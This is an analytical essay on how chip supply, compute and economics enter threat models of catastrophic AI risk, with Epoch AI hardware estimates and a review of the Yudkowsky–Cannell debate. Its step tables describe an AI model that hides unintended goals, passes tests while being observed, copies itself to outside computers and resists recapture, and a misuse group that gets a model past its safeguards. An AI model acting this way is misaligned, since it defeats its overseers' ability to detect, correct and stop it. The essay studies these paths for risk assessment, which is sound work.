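# Evidence on hardware, compute and economics in threat models of catastrophic AI risk

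## What is a threat model, and which of its claims depend on hardware and money?

A threat model for catastrophic AI risk describes how the present situation could lead, step by step, to harm on a very large scale. It specifies an actor, which may be a criminal group, a state, a company or an AI system, and what each step requires. Some requirements are quantities, such as computer chips, money, working hours or months, which analysts can estimate from sales figures and company accounts. Others concern the properties of an AI model, such as whether it comes out of training with goals its developer never intended, and cannot be determined from financial figures.

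Writers on AI risk do not all use the term "threat model" in the same way. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. Shah adds that both models should concern the same system. This matters for cost estimates because it is easy to estimate the cost of a modest system in the development model and then assume a far stronger one in the risk model. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because "threat" suggests a hostile actor, and some AI risks have none. Chin instead maps "risk pathways" from a hazard through an event to a consequence. The difference is mostly in wording if "actor" can include an AI system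 or a company that means no harm.

Published threat models often do not specify the steps that would lead to catastrophe. Meta's safety framework describes a structured process for working out how different threat actors could use AI to cause catastrophic outcomes, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not identifying the individual steps of each pathway precisely enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main evidence gaps on loss of control.

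### Catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

Definitions of a catastrophe differ by a factor of tens of thousands in the number of casualties they require. Chin uses the term for several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political order worldwide, and reserves "existential" for risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A claim about what it would cost to cause a catastrophe means little unless we know which definition it uses.

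The two main kinds of path to catastrophe are misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people meant to control them. The summary of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) lists helping someone develop a weapon and evading the control of a developer or user as separate routes to a catastrophic risk.

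Loss of control is the harder of the two to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower threshold, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Both works distinguish an active form, in which the system works against oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer supervise them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if disruption is severe enough. If that is right, some paths to loss of control need fewer resources than the usual takeover scenario, since causing disorder takes fewer resources than running a replacement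 government.

### What chips do and how people count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it requires a computer to do an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing many of these operations at once. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022. Nvidia's 2016 flagship, the P100, cost $5,700, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The same step in a threat model can therefore appear to be getting more expensive if it is priced by the number of chips, and cheaper if it is priced by the amount of computation.

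SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its category of "large" developers begins at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. One H100 running at its full rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 1,600 years to do 10²⁶ operations. Twenty thousand H100s would take about a month at that speed, but longer in practice because real clusters run well below their rated speed.

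Since chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100e by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that developers now widely use to train and run models. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on paper specifications and can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Counting potential AI workers in H100e alone will therefore understate how fast their number rises.

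The same chips can be used for training, inference and R&D, and different threat models depend on different uses. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing a model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that has trained a model can run many copies of it. R&D compute is used for experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer uses for research, training and inference, and keeps this separate from how much each company owns, a distinction that matters because an actor can rent compute it could not afford to buy.

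Hardware is only part of what makes models better. Researchers also find methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is software progress. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, a design for neural networks that turned computing power and data into capability far more efficiently, though its inventors had about as much of both as their predecessors. Effective compute combines the two by multiplication. With invented numbers:

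Year 1: 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute × 1 = 1 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP  
Year 2: 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute × 3 = 12 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP

In the second year, the developer uses four times as many operations and gets three times as much from each, which is equivalent to using twelve times as many with the first year's methods. Another developer who wants only the first year's capability now needs a third of the operations it took then. Software progress therefore improves the strongest models and also reduces the computation needed to match earlier ones. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally, which may not be true.

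### Two paths, step by step

The following path is one of many possible routes to active loss of control.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. A developer trains a model that can carry out long, complex work without supervision. | Training and R&D compute, skilled staff, money |
| 2. Training leaves the model with goals the developer did not intend. | No resource threshold |
| 3. The model behaves well in tests, and the developer misses the problem. | No resource threshold |
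| 4. The developer runs many copies and gives them access to important systems. | Inference compute, and someone willing to pay for it |
| 5. Some copies obtain computers or money outside the developer's control. | Chips, money, time |
| 6. People try to regain control and fail. | Chips and money to keep the copies running; the rest depends on how people respond |

"No resource threshold" means that nobody can name a sum above which a hidden goal always comes to light, or one below which a model is sure to acquire it. Money is still relevant, and developers spend a good deal on testing. The steps correspond fairly closely to the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Capability has a price, propensity does not, and deployment depends partly on economics,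 since competition can press companies to widen a system's permissions or to cut back on safeguards that are slow and costly to build. Passive loss of control does not involve steps 2, 3 and 5, and what remains is mostly an economic argument about why people would go on delegating.

A misuse path, in general terms, looks like this.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. A group decides to cause mass harm. | No resource threshold |
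| 2. It obtains a capable model by training one, paying for access or downloading an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). | Anything from a frontier developer's budget to a subscription |
| 3. It gets the model to help despite the safeguards, and no one notices. | No resource threshold |
| 4. It works through its plan with the model's help. | Inference compute, labour, time |
| 5. It acquires materials and equipment and attempts the attack. | Money, labour, time |
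| 6. The authorities do not stop the attempt, and defences do not contain the harm. | Mostly the defenders' resources |

The second step can cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the route. Sastry and colleagues also caution that some specialised models reach impressive ability with far less compute than frontier systems use, so a shortage of chips may not be an obstacle.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe misuse with four quantities: how many actors attempt a kind of attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate all four without AI, as a baseline, and then ask what AI adds. Costs most clearly affect the first two. If AI halves the labour in step 4, more groups can afford to try and each can try more often, even if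 each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

It also matters which step gets cheaper, because help with a step that was always cheap changes little. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), researchers asked experts what each phase of past attacks had cost relative to the others. They were looking for bottlenecks, which Murray and colleagues describe as steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's total resources. Murray and colleagues prefer to identify bottlenecks by how likely each step is to succeed, which they think may carry over better from one kind of risk to another. Their approach can also identify steps that are cheap but nearly always fail, which a comparison of costs would miss. Cost is still the more direct measure for steps where the doubt is about chips or money.

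### Comparing what a step requires with what an actor can obtain

An analyst can test any step that requires resources by estimating the range of resources it could plausibly require and the range the actor could plausibly obtain. If the lowest estimate of what the actor could obtain exceeds the highest estimate of what the step requires, resources do not prevent the step. If the highest estimate of what the actor could obtain is below the lowest estimate of what the step requires, the actor cannot carry out the step at the date being considered. If the ranges overlap, the data do not settle the question, but a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs in turn, can show which input is responsible.

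Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If a step in a threat model needs 100,000 smuggled H100e, the supply is sufficient anywhere in that range, and if it needs 3 million, the supply is too small throughout. The uncertainty matters if the step needs one million, because the supply is too small at the median but sufficient at the upper end. Quoting only the median would then wrongly suggest that the question is settled.

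A conclusion that an actor lacks the resources for a path should state the date it applies to, because the range of compute available and the range required are converging. The computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, while software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. The conclusion also rules out only the path as written, and the actor may have another. A conclusion that the actor has enough resources is weaker still, because it removes one objection to the path without showing whether the actor can complete the steps that have no resource threshold.

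### Evidence and its reliability

The best figures come from company filings and sales records. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips and 4 million chips of the preceding Hopper generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's method had given 2.54 million and 4.3 million. These errors, of about 15 per cent or less, are small compared with most uncertainties in a threat model. Across chip makers, the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's sales data mostly span a factor of about two.

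The evidence for other companies is weaker. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses satellite data and Amazon's statements to place about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at two sites. Its total of 2 to 3 million depends on the inference that those sites hold roughly half of the stock. For Huawei, the paper relies on outside analysts, who disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and the US Commerce Department projected 200,000, although the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. The paper follows SemiAnalysis for the newer and faster chip and gives a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval is probably too narrow, because the broker Bernstein expected a different mix of chip models, which comes to about 390,000 H100e at the same conversion rates.

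Experiments are the main evidence for the steps that do not depend on money, and this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the steps that do. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on eight properties that active loss of control might involve, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored high on external validity, meaning that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. On autonomous replication, which bears on step 5 of the first path, the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the grades are weak evidence about current systems. More testing may not provide strong evidence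 either, because a fully realistic experiment on the most dangerous properties could, as Uuk and colleagues observe, be one that no responsible researcher would run. For misuse, uplift studies measure the labour a model saves by comparing people who have one with people who have only, say, the internet. However, these studies use chosen tasks and volunteers who may not resemble an attacker.

Bengio and colleagues use nationally representative surveys to compare the spread of AI with that of the personal computer. Surveys work well for measuring how many people use AI, but less well for quantities that respondents cannot observe directly, such as how much AI speeds up a whole research team.

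Where none of this exists, modellers ask experts. Murray and colleagues, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, do so for most of their inputs because so few recorded harms trace back to AI. The experts give a most likely value and an interval for each input, following a structured procedure for combining several people's judgements. Murray and colleagues defend putting numbers on such guesses because numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and none appears, reviewers can see the failure and look for its cause, whereas a forecast that harm will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any outcome. This defence is stronger for frequent harms such as cybercrime, where forecasts can be compared with new losses each year, than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

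## What can an argument without numbers establish?

The classic argument that AI could become uncontrollable contains no prices, chip counts or dates. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

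The conclusion needs a further premise. Suppose the first machine improves on human designers by one unit, and each later machine adds a fixed fraction of the improvement before it. If the fraction is a half, the improvements run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the total never exceeds 2, even though every machine designs a better one. The total grows without limit only if the fraction is 1 or more. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Even with this premise, if every generation took twenty years to build, intelligence would grow without limit but too slowly to count as an explosion.

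The case that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous rests on separate claims about goals, since an explosion need not do any harm. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) summarises two such claims, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro helped to develop. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. For example, a system that can work out how many paperclips each possible action would produce becomes a capable agent that pursues paperclips if those answers guide its behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give an agent reason to acquire energy, matter and computing power, and to stop others from changing its goals. An agent needs energy whether it wants to fill space with flourishing civilisations or with giant cheesecakes. An AI could therefore harm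 people without wanting to.

This argument refutes the claims that intelligence brings benevolence and that a machine must be malicious to be dangerous. It doesn't show that an AI would seize what it wants. A reason to acquire resources is as much a reason to earn them as to seize them, and the choice depends on the drawbacks of each. Yudkowsky treats the theft of poorly defended computers as an investment that may or may not be worthwhile, depending on the AI's abilities and the society around it.

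### Where the abstract case depends on quantities

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the strongest proponents of the case, wrote the 2013 paper because the central question is quantitative: what return does an AI get when it invests its abilities in improving itself? He uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, as an illustration, but says he is not arguing by analogy. A reactor's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The Chicago reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from delayed decays. With the same *k* and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

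In AI research, the delays come from experiments, training runs and chip factories. So an argument that returns are high is incomplete unless it accounts for how long each round of improvement takes.

Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. Chess programs fit this pattern, since exponentially more computing power produces only a linear rise in playing strength. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, much as earlier technologies did, though the economy might eventually double every few months. In an "explosion", a single system improves very quickly because, unlike any human inventor, it can use its gains to improve its own speed and algorithms. Yudkowsky supports the explosion case with human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence.

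In the explosion scenario, the AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, without first having to build new chip factories. The scenario therefore assumes that better software can be found, that testing it takes little time, and that enough machines are already within reach. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system, but had no measured value for either. Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its curve of returns and to state which historical observations would refute it. Economists have since taken up this project with equations for self-accelerating research. Yudkowsky also limited the question to how fast an AI could improve if it tried its hardest and met no new obstacles, so the answer would be an upper limit on speed rather than a forecast.

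### Cannell's reply from the physics of the brain

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics processors and studied neuroscience, tried to measure how much more efficient than the brain computers could become. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell reasons that if the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows in practice, computers could keep improving a millionfold after matching it. That would take about two decades at past rates, and perhaps much less if AI did the research. If the brain is already near the limit, matching it will use up most of the available improvement, and a sudden leap in hardware becomes much less likely. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) uses this argument against Yudkowsky's statement that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

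Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations per second at its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, on 10 watts. Each operation therefore uses 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 620,000 electronvolts (eV). Landauer's limit, the physical minimum, is about 0.02 eV of heat for each bit of information erased at room temperature. Cannell argues that reliable erasure in an ordinary computer takes 0.1 to 1 eV, and that a synapse does much more than erase a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored value, at a precision Cannell estimates at about 8 bits. An analogue device needs around 100,000 charge carriers, at 0.1 eV each, to do this.

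Sending signals along wires also takes energy, which Cannell estimates at a minimum of 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre. For the whole brain, the synapses would then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt and the wiring up to about another watt. On these figures, the brain's energy efficiency is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a conventional computer of its kind.

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts that physics sets a minimum but gives a far lower one. Nothing in thermodynamics requires analogue multiplication, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers need erase only about 16 bits. The two sides differ over the minimum much more than over the brain:

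| Minimum for one 8-bit multiplication | Energy | How far above it the brain operates |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, analogue and conventional | about 10,000 eV | about 60 times |
| DaemonicSigil, digital and ideal | under 0.32 eV | about 2 million times |

The lower row roughly supports Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, if he meant the limit for any physically possible computer. Cannell thinks he meant conventional ones, and conceded in the discussion that "limits for conventional computation" would have been more careful wording. Cannell's comparison also depends on what a synapse computes. One commenter pointed out that a single spike involves thousands of ions and neurotransmitter molecules, which seems excessive if the result is one bit. Cannell answered that the synapse also stores a value and updates it, as a weight in an artificial network does. Two experts interviewed by the funder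 Open Philanthropy in 2020 leaned against Cannell's view. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected that sending a bit along a nerve fibre doesn't come near it either.

Cannell's claim about the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire held up worst. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), and one entry analysed a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. With one watt of signal going in, the cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than a hundred times below Cannell's supposed minimum. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about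 chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) explains why real chips still come close to Cannell's figure. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry the signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both, and because losses rise with the square of the voltage, the wires lose several hundred thousand times more energy than necessary. Devices that would close this gap exist as ideas and laboratory prototypes, but Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

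By the time Gietelink Oldenziel announced the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organizer had become "much more skeptical" and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid, but still considered many of the design trade-offs sensible. That seems right. Cannell did not find a law of physics that stops computers from greatly surpassing the brain, but the estimates do describe the chips that factories make now, and an independent estimate for them is roughly similar. Cannell thinks that graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses an estimate of about 200-fold further improvement for the current type of chip and about a millionfold or more for technology that approaches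 Landauer's limit.

### Does energy efficiency matter?

Several critics accepted the physics for the sake of argument but denied that it made AI safer, because a developer can build a larger computer instead of a more efficient one. Aeroplanes are useful for their speed, even though a bird flies further on the same energy. One commenter in the prize discussion noted that an AI drawing a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. At 10 kilowatts, it would cost $1.50 an hour if electricity were 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell agreed that the supply of GPUs was by far the tighter constraint.

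Cannell's argument from supply is therefore stronger. For a neural network, the self-improvement Yudkowsky describes would normally mean designing a better network and training it again, which takes compute. Cannell estimated in 2023 that fewer than a million high-end GPUs existed. Running together at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would perform about 10²⁶ operations in a day. If a human-level system takes 10²⁶ operations to train and the next level takes ten times as many, an AI that controlled every one of those GPUs would need about ten days for a single step. An explosion within hours would then be impossible unless the AI found a way to learn with much less compute. If human level takes only 10²⁴ operations, the same GPUs could complete the first step in a few hours and the second in about a day.

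The number of chips in this calculation is already out of date. Nvidia had shipped about seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025. Even at Cannell's rate per chip, which is low for newer chips, they could perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a day, and the ten-day step would take less than two days. The result depends just as much on the estimate for training. If reaching human level takes 10²⁸ operations, the next step would take more than five months on the larger stock of chips. Both versions also assume that every chip in the world works on one job without loss, and Cannell thinks that inefficient communication between distant sites could make each step 10 to 100 times longer.

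Forethought estimates that better software could eventually reduce these requirements, increasing effective compute by a factor of about 10¹², with a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. The calculation assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and that training a future AI system would take 10²⁹. If the two computations are equally useful, present methods are 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. The remaining factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ is a judgement about how far better data and algorithms could surpass the brain's efficiency. Cannell expects a much smaller gain, because evolution searched for learning algorithms for hundreds of millions of years and researchers arrived at similar ones.

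Much of this disagreement is about how much compute present methods need to match a person. If Cannell's estimate of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ is right, they are already close to the brain's efficiency and an AI would have little to improve, while Forethought's much higher figure leaves a great deal of room. A high requirement would make each round of retraining slower, but it would also mean that more efficient methods probably exist. The room for improvement is also weak evidence of how fast progress would be, since, as Forethought acknowledges, diminishing returns could slow it long before physical limits do.

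Cannell's case is thus fairly good against one threat model, in which an AI improves its hardware many thousandfold within days. It is much weaker against an AI that improves mainly through better software, which is where Yudkowsky's scenario begins. Cannell does not regard AI as safe either. If AI does end humanity, Cannell expects it to happen slowly, as people lose out economically, and the energy a multiplication uses does not make that less likely.

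### The argument from slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different reply from economic history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that capabilities may advance quickly but argue that the world will change more slowly. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the time organisations take to adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory around the production line, and electricity hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after the first central power station. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators want evidence before they rely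 on a system.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan later restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast, so their argument no longer depends on doubting how capable the models will become. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

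How reassuring slow adoption is depends on the threat model. It delays passive loss of control, because people cannot depend on a system that institutions have not yet adopted. It also delays any path that needs AI throughout the power grid or the armed forces. But an AI company can use its own model for its own research without persuading outside customers or reorganising institutions such as hospitals, and a criminal group would not wait for regulatory approval.

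Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail in minor uses long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is persuasive for a system that is merely unreliable. But a system that behaves well because it is being observed would pass the same trials, and longer trials would not by themselves expose it.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection to reasoning from precedents is that analysts should explain what produced past growth before they extend it. People could not use the gains from any earlier invention, from farming to the computer, to enlarge or speed up their own brains. If electrification took forty years because managers and workers had to learn new ways of working, AI systems that do the managing and the work might remove part of the delay. If it took that long because buildings and machines wear out slowly and owners replace them one at a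 time, AI would shorten the delay much less. Historians have evidence on what caused the delay, which would be more useful in a threat model than the average delay across past technologies.

### Measurable inputs and uncheckable arguments

A defender of the abstract case can object that a model built from data may describe only the part of the problem that was easy to count, since company accounts record chip sales but there is no similar record of hidden goals. The objection has some merit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires both sufficient hardware, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and dangerous goals, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.8. The product lies between 0.005 and 0.72. If research on chips narrows the first range to between 0.69 and 0.71, the product still lies between about 0.007 and 0.57. Most of the uncertainty remains, although a report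 with nine pages on chips and one on goals could easily give the impression that it had been resolved.

The objection is a reason to state the unmeasured inputs as prominently as the measured ones, but the measured ones still matter because they can rule a path out. If the research had shown that the hardware was unobtainable, the product would have been close to zero regardless of the probability of dangerous goals.

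Opponents of the abstract argument complain that nothing could disprove it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that they want to engage with their critics but can find no standard argument or single text to answer. They have a stake in the dispute, since the critics say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. One reader replied that insisting on a single kind of evidence is a mistake in debate that Yudkowsky had written about long before. The reply is partly right, since a mathematical proof or a sound deduction does not need an experiment. But the intelligence explosion is a prediction about machines, so its defenders should be able to name some observation that would make it less likely.

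The 2013 paper meets that standard, at least in intention, because it calls for curves that history could contradict. Looser versions of the argument in online debate often don't. When Cannell argued that efficiency gains were limited, critics answered that the AI could use more chips, optical connections, or vats of brain tissue, and one wrote that "it only takes one loophole". One workable route is indeed enough, but each has its own requirements and earliest possible date, and a long list of routes adds nothing if none would work in the period under discussion. If someone moves to another route whenever one is ruled out by numbers, and never lowers their overall probability, then no numerical evidence could change their belief.

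Cannell suggests treating every year of smooth progress as evidence against a sudden explosion. It is evidence, but its strength depends on what the theory predicted. If a theory gave an explosion a 5 per cent chance each year, ten years without one would reduce its odds by about 40 per cent against a rival that ruled one out. If it predicted an explosion only after AI could do the work of the best researchers, smooth progress before that point would be almost no evidence against it. Proponents can make their view testable by naming that point in advance.

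### Premises that no hardware figure can settle

The most important premise of this kind concerns the goals that training gives a system. Under the orthogonality thesis, minds with almost any goal are possible, but this leaves open which of them developers will produce. Yudkowsky has argued that the range of possible minds is so wide that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person does from a petunia. Cannell replies that developers train models on enormous quantities of human writing, which partly copies the way people think, including their biases, so they are not drawing minds at random from that range. Cannell adds that this does not guarantee good behaviour, as people are capable of wanting power. Both accounts are compatible with any number of chips and any training cost.

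The same is true of whether a trained system reasons about its goals as the instrumental convergence thesis describes, or whether many copies of it would cooperate against their developer. Money influences both indirectly, since it determines which behaviour companies reward in training and how much testing they do. But the direct evidence has to come from experiments on the models, such as those that Uuk and colleagues graded.

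## How much AI hardware is there, and who controls it?

There is no public register of the world's AI chips. Most figures come from one research group, Epoch AI, which infers the number of chips largely from what their makers earn. An error in its method would affect most of the estimates.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI subtracts the few per cent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue that probably came from software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by its price.

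Nvidia's B300 was its biggest earner among AI chips in the quarter from July to September 2025. In the data that Epoch AI published in January 2026, its sales come to about $23.3 billion at roughly $43,000 a chip, and each chip counts as 2.53 H100e:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips  
541,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100e

The price is the weakest input, because Nvidia publishes no price list. For the B300, Epoch AI relied on analysts' figures for whole server racks, a report of what Apple paid, and the cost of the chip's extra memory. These suggest a price between $38,000 and $49,000. That range alone would put the number of chips between 475,000 and 612,000, and the published 90 per cent interval is only slightly wider, at 461,000 to 638,000.

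Repeating the calculation for other chips, with different methods for other makers, gives a total for the quarter:

| Maker | Chips sold, July–September 2025 | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.03 million | 2.37 million | 61% |
| Google | 0.78 million | 0.80 million | 20% |
| Amazon | 0.58 million | 0.39 million | 10% |
| AMD | 0.11 million | 0.20 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.20 million | 0.13 million | 3% |
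| Total | 2.70 million | 3.89 million | |

Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it buys. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom, which arranges the chips' production, by a price per chip calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

The figure in Amazon's row is probably too high. The January data imply that Amazon received about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, but the company has since disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Some of the difference may be chips awaiting installation. If the whole difference is error, the estimate of the world total at the end of 2025 is about 740,000 H100e too high, or roughly 4 per cent.

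### The world total and its growth

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The totals exclude gaming chips. They also don't subtract chips that have worn out, but this matters little while most of the stock is less than two years old.

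The total has probably doubled since then. Makers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales have kept growing at the current trend of 2.5-fold a year, makers had sold nearly 40 million H100e in total by the end of September 2026. Applying Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year to the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025 gives a similar total, about 42 million.

Growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI had previously fitted a single exponential curve to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every seven months. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* put growth at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

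Most of the fall from 3.3 to 2.5 probably comes from leaving the 2023 surge out of the fitted period, so it isn't evidence that sales suddenly weakened. Nvidia's sales illustrate this. They were about 74,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2022, then 343,000, 832,000 and 2.37 million in the same quarter of the next three years. They therefore grew 4.6-fold, then 2.4-fold, then 2.9-fold. The average was 3.2-fold a year, which is lower than growth in the first year and higher than growth in the other two.

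The new rate lies outside the earlier estimate's 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That interval covered uncertainty about the slope of one steady trend and did not allow for the trend changing. Forecasts that treat such an interval as the full range of possible futures will be overconfident.

Over three years the two rates diverge a good deal:

3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 36  
2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 16

Starting from 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, quarterly sales would reach about 144 million in the last quarter of 2028 at the older growth rate and about 63 million at the newer one. At the newer rate, they would reach 144 million about eleven months later. The revision therefore changes estimates of when enough chips will exist for some step in a threat model by less than a year, but it changes estimates of how many AI systems could be running on a given date by a factor of 2.3.

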